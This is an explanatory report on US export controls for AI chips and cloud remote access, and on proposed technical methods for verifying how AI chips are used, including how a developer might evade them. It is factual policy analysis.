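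In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. His estimate looks low after Scott's approval, though a similar measure dropped out of the previous year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

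As of December 4, the act was not law and its final text was not public. If Trump signs it this month with the March deadlines unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require a first mechanism, and any stronger one might not be required until the end of 2030.

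## Verifying what AI chips are used for

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Some of those data centers are in Malaysia. Pinging the chips there could confirm their location, but not who was renting them or what they were used for.

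### Renting a chip in another country

A customer who rents AI chips reserves them through a cloud company, uploads a program and data over the internet, and downloads the result. After a training run, the result is the model's weights. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on one hard drive. A Chinese company can therefore get the same model whether the chips are in Shanghai or Malaysia.

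For years American export rules did not cover remote access to chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the policy to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A data center abroad could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

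The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that freedom on November 19, 2026, in the same interim final rule that added license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide license requirement BIS had declined to enforce.

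Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about the speed of an H100, has a TPP of 16,000. The threshold is therefore equal to 750 such chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single unit. A data center also needs a license if it starts serving such customers above the threshold after receiving its chips. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so these data centers' past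 conduct may be in question too.

A Chinese company that wants chips in a third country now faces different rules depending on whether it would own or rent them. BIS presumes it will deny a license for chips that the company would own. It decides case by case on chips for a data center that would rent the company more than about 750 of them. The new control on remote access does not apply to smaller rentals.

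The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. BIS reasons that they pose a smaller security threat than advanced AI models. But both can run on the same chips, so applying the exemption requires knowing what the chips are computing.

### What a cloud company knows

The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Banks call this kind of check "know your customer". Chinese buyers of H200-class chips already have a similar duty.

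A cloud company would typically ask for the customer's registration papers, owners and intended use, and compare the names with government lists. It would have to repeat the check when ownership changed. Such checks failed at Haas, and a new company in Singapore with a hidden Chinese parent would be at least as hard to identify. If the customer is a reseller, the cloud company also has to find out who the reseller's customers are.

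A cloud company has two advantages over a company that sells hardware. It deals with its customer continuously, so it can see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and who pays. A ten-person startup that keeps 5,000 chips busy day and night should attract attention. The cloud company can also cut off access within minutes, without recovering any hardware.

It also has the same weakness as the McDonnell Douglas case, where the company had to report on a customer it wanted to keep. A cloud company that turns away a large customer loses the income and may be left with idle chips. Even an honest provider that knows who its customer is may not know what the customer's program does, since customers expect their code and data to stay private.

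### The bills on remote access

The November rule works through licenses for chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would control remote access itself. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access and punish violations, as it does for exports.

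The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (GovInfo, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*). Senator David McCormick's bill of the same name, introduced in December 2025, also went there (wtfvote.us, *Remote Access Security Act*). Neither bill seems to be among the three chip measures that Senator Scott approved for the defense bill in December 2026.

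A third proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in June 2026, and Gottheimer said American companies needed "legal clarity" to make such reports. Clearer law would help a provider that already wants to report a customer, but a voluntary system gives providers little reason to look for misuse.

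### Counting operations

The simplest technical measure would be a meter that counts a chip's operations. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 percent of that speed on average. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough for one large training run. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens would therefore take:

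6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The meter could show the same total as the training run if the chips were instead running a finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third as many as training, so the same 400-billion-weight model could process about 39 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 39 billion answers in 90 days, or roughly 430 million a day. A popular chatbot could plausibly produce that many.

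The hour meters in the McDonnell Douglas licenses had the same limitation, but an inspector could at least have compared the hours with the number of finished parts. For chips, an inspector could compare the number of operations the chips performed with the number of answers the company says it delivered. But answers are only text, and a company could invent billions of records of them much more cheaply than a factory could make fake wing spars.

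A meter is better for ruling out a large training run than for proving one. At the same 40 percent speed, the 750 chips at the November rule's threshold would need 1,200 days to perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If a data center's total operations are far below what a forbidden run would need, inspectors can rule out the data center without knowing what its chips computed, as long as the meter is accurate and the work did not continue elsewhere.

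### Shavit's three-part design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to examine the training run itself. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. The aim was to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of specialized chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. The design has three parts:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
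2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Governments monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

The first part takes advantage of the size of large runs. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, have taken part in a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one of them took part is:

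1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors would thus need to examine only a tiny fraction of the chips, if their list is complete and the snapshots are genuine. A small run would be much harder to find. If it used 100 chips, the same inspection would have about a 3 percent chance of including one of them.

The second part builds on "proof of learning", an idea from a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues. Training changes the weights a little at each step, and a developer can save copies of them, called checkpoints. The developer also records the data and settings used between checkpoints. An inspector can then start from one checkpoint and repeat the recorded steps. If the result doesn't match the next checkpoint, the record is wrong.

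The inspector can recompute a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints instead of repeating the whole run. If a record has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them, an inspector who recomputes 20 has about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one false one. If only one interval is false, the chance falls to 2 percent. Recomputing 20 intervals takes 2 percent of the original computation, which for the run in the earlier example is equivalent to using 200 chips for 90 days.

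Exact matches are also hard to get because AI chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which thousands of chips add up their numbers. Two honest training runs may therefore end with slightly different weights. The inspector has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide a change within it. Shavit presented the design as a set of narrower technical problems still to solve, including a new version of proof of learning.

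Shavit intended the system to leave consumer devices alone and to keep developers' models, data and training settings confidential. Keeping them confidential is difficult because the inspector needs all three to repeat a training step.

### Five ways to check a job

Later work added other kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The layers are meant to make a cheater defeat several at once. The paper covers both training and the use of finished models. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

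The main proposals differ in what they record and how much they expose:

| Method | What it records | Who checks it | What it reveals about the owner | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed usage logs | Operations, times, and which chips worked together | A regulator or outside auditor | How much computing the owner does, and when | Some chips can sign reports; detailed job logs are a design |
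| Training snapshots | Weights at intervals during a run | An inspector who recomputes part of the run | Weights, data and settings, unless the check is sealed | Design |
| Traffic and power measurement | Data passing between groups of chips, and electricity use | Whoever controls the meters | The scale and daily rhythm of the work | Meters exist; their use to verify jobs is a design |
| Workload approval | Which programs a chip may run | A reviewer beforehand, then the chip | The program, to the reviewer | Code signing exists; approval of AI jobs is a design |
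| Data center inspection | Equipment, cabling and staff accounts | Inspectors on site | The layout and equipment | In use for checking location; inspection of jobs is a proposal |

#### Logs and approved programs

A usage log could record when a job started and ended, how many operations it took and which chips exchanged data. The chip would sign each entry with its private key, so any change to the entry could be detected. Each entry could also include a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry, so that a missing entry could be detected too.

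Unlike a simple meter, such a log would show whether 10,000 chips worked together on one job for 90 days or in groups of 16, which is more typical of serving users. But it would still depend on the owner to describe each job, just as the daily logbooks in the McDonnell Douglas licenses depended on the factory.

At least one working tool connects a model to the computation that produced it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites AICert, open-source software from the company Mithril Security for "verifiable training". It can help a developer show which program and data went into a model. A developer with something to hide would have no reason to use it unless the law or the chip required it.

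Under workload approval, a chip would run only programs with a valid signature from a reviewer. This resembles the condition on part programs and passwords in the McDonnell Douglas licenses. The chip could enforce the rule at the moment of use, which none of the other four methods does.

Deciding what to approve is difficult. AI developers change their programs often, so a reviewer who had to read every version would hold up ordinary work. The same program can train a small model or a very large one, depending on the data and the number of chips. It might therefore be more practical to approve limits, such as no more than 500 chips on one job, and let the owner choose the program.

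*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, cites two designs that could support such limits. Offline licensing, in which a chip's firmware requires a renewable license, would limit how much work the chip could do but would not identify the work. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a protected processor that monitors how the AI chip is used and enforces rules that can change. This processor could in principle both limit the amount of work and identify it, but it would need new hardware, so it would not help with the chips already abroad.

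#### Traffic and power

Measuring the traffic between chips could show whether they are training a model or serving users, without anyone reading the data. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips work on the same model and have to combine their results after every step. Chips that serve users can work in small, separate groups, because one person's question does not depend on another's.

The difference in traffic can be very large. Suppose inspectors divide the 10,000 chips into 20 groups and allow each group only one outside connection of one gigabit per second. The simplest way to combine the groups' results is to exchange an update for all 400 billion weights at every step. At two bytes per weight, the update is 800 gigabytes, or 6,400 gigabits. Sending it takes 6,400 seconds, almost two hours. If each step covers 16 million tokens, the 90-day run has to complete a step about every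 ten seconds, so it would be impossible in this form.

The limit would hardly affect the chatbot. At about four bytes per token, its 430 million daily answers total 1.7 terabytes of text, or an average of 0.16 gigabits per second for all 20 groups together. Images and video would need more. Each group could still train a model alone, but in 90 days it could perform only a twentieth of the original total computation.

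Power use is a weaker signal. A training run usually keeps its chips busy around the clock, while chips serving users are busier at some times of day than others. But a company may fill quiet hours with other work, and a cheater could run pointless calculations to imitate either pattern. The UN's electricity sensors in Iraq had a similar limit.

#### Inspectors in the data center

An inspector who walks through a data center can count the chips, trace the cables to see which chips can work together, and check whether anyone has bypassed a meter. The cables do not show what the chips did last month, and many data centers can switch between training and serving users without moving a cable. To learn more, the inspector would have to examine the logs, question the staff and compare their answers.

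*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often make up for verification technology that is not yet ready. The UN inspections in Iraq support this, but the inspectors had rights that hardly any country would grant voluntarily. The argument therefore depends on governments wanting an agreement enough to admit inspectors.

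### Checking a model without copying it

Owners will object that inspection exposes trade secrets, and their objection is stronger for AI than for machine tools. An inspector who sees a wing spar may learn something about how the factory made it, but would still lack the factory's equipment. An inspector who copied 800 gigabytes of a model's weights would have the product of the entire training run. The training data and settings could be almost as valuable to a competitor.

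Fingerprints partly protect the developer's secrets. During the run, the developer could give the inspector only the fingerprints of its checkpoints, data and program. These reveal almost nothing about the files' contents, but if the developer later substituted a different file, its fingerprint would not match. If the inspector chooses 20 intervals to examine, the developer has to produce the files for only those intervals.

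*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a related idea from arms control, a "cryptographic escrow" for treaty declarations. A government would hand over its whole declaration in protected form, then reveal it piece by piece as verification went on. This would prevent the government from changing the unrevealed pieces, but it would not prove that the original declaration was true.

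The inspector still needs somewhere to recompute the chosen intervals. One option is a sealed set of computers at the developer's site that receives the files, repeats the steps and reports only whether the results match. Inspectors could watch the equipment while the developer made sure that no copy of the files left the room. But both sides would have to trust the hardware. The developer would worry that it had a hidden way to copy the weights, and the inspector would worry that it reported a match regardless of the results.

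Some of the components for such a system exist. Nvidia designed the "confidential computing" mode on its H100 chips to keep cloud companies and other outsiders from seeing a customer's data while the chip is working on it. Verification is harder than this because the owner of the computer may be the one trying to cheat, and has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

Logs and traffic measurements expose much less, but a competitor who knew that a company had just put 10,000 chips on a single job could still guess that a new model was coming. An agreement could reduce this risk by delaying reports for some months, but this would also delay the discovery of violations.

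### Chips that nobody declared

All five methods apply only to data centers that inspectors know about, so a developer could pass every inspection at a declared site and train a forbidden model somewhere else. To prevent this, Shavit proposed tracking chips through the supply chain, but large numbers have already escaped that kind of tracking. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China over two years would be enough for 46 clusters of 10,000 chips each, though smugglers probably scattered them among many buyers.

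A large hidden cluster would still leave physical traces. *How to Catch a GPU* cites the data sheet for Nvidia's DGX H100 server, which holds eight chips and can draw 10.2 kilowatts. Ten thousand chips would fill 1,250 of these servers and draw up to about 13 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is roughly what 10,000 American homes use on average. The paper also cites an American primer on the branch of intelligence that identifies targets by physical signs, such as heat and other emissions. But a factory can use 13 megawatts too, so power consumption alone would not identify a data center.

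People may be a better source, since a cluster of that size needs technicians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Insiders helped expose both the Toshiba sale and Iraq's weapons programs, which is a reason to take the whistleblower layer in Baker and colleagues' paper seriously. However, an informant may not come forward in time.

### Runs that do not look like training

A developer could also divide a run among several data centers so that each stayed below the November rule's threshold. Fourteen sites with 720 chips each would all be under it, but together they would have more than 10,000 chips. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the chips at linked data centers. It is less clear whether sites with different owners count as linked when only a customer's software connects them. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on how BIS adds up computing power. The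 comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

Inspectors could also find such a run from the traffic between the sites, but developers are learning to train with less traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites work by the company Prime Intellect on decentralized training. If the groups in the earlier example combined their results only every 500 steps, the 6,400 seconds of sending would average about 13 seconds per step, and the run would take a little over twice as long. Compressing the updates to a tenth of their size would reduce the delay to about 1.3 seconds per step. These shortcuts may make the model worse, but a traffic limit set for ordinary training would no longer stop the run. A lower limit could stop it, but if set too low it would also interfere with the chatbot.

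Comparing customer records across cloud companies would catch some of these cases without new hardware. Each provider would see only a customer with 720 chips, while a regulator with all the records could notice that 14 customers shared a parent company. This would work only if the ownership checks were good, and it would give the regulator a detailed picture of the cloud market.

Training increasingly includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users. If producing them took up 80 percent of a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a meter that counted only the adjustments would show about 6 × 10²⁴. A rule could cover all the operations that contribute to a model, but inspectors would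 still need to identify them.

Fingerprints of model weights could help inspectors tell whether chips are running a chatbot or helping to train a model. A chatbot may run on the same weights for weeks, while chips that produce attempts for reinforcement learning need updated weights repeatedly as training proceeds. An inspector could compare fingerprints from different days without seeing the weights. Frequent changes would be a reason to ask questions, though they could also occur at a cloud company whose customers load many different models.

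The hardest case is a model that never changes but generates text to train another model. Its chips would have the same traffic, fingerprints and operation count as chips running a chatbot with millions of users. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to trace where the answers went, and a company that serves the public has good reason to keep that private.
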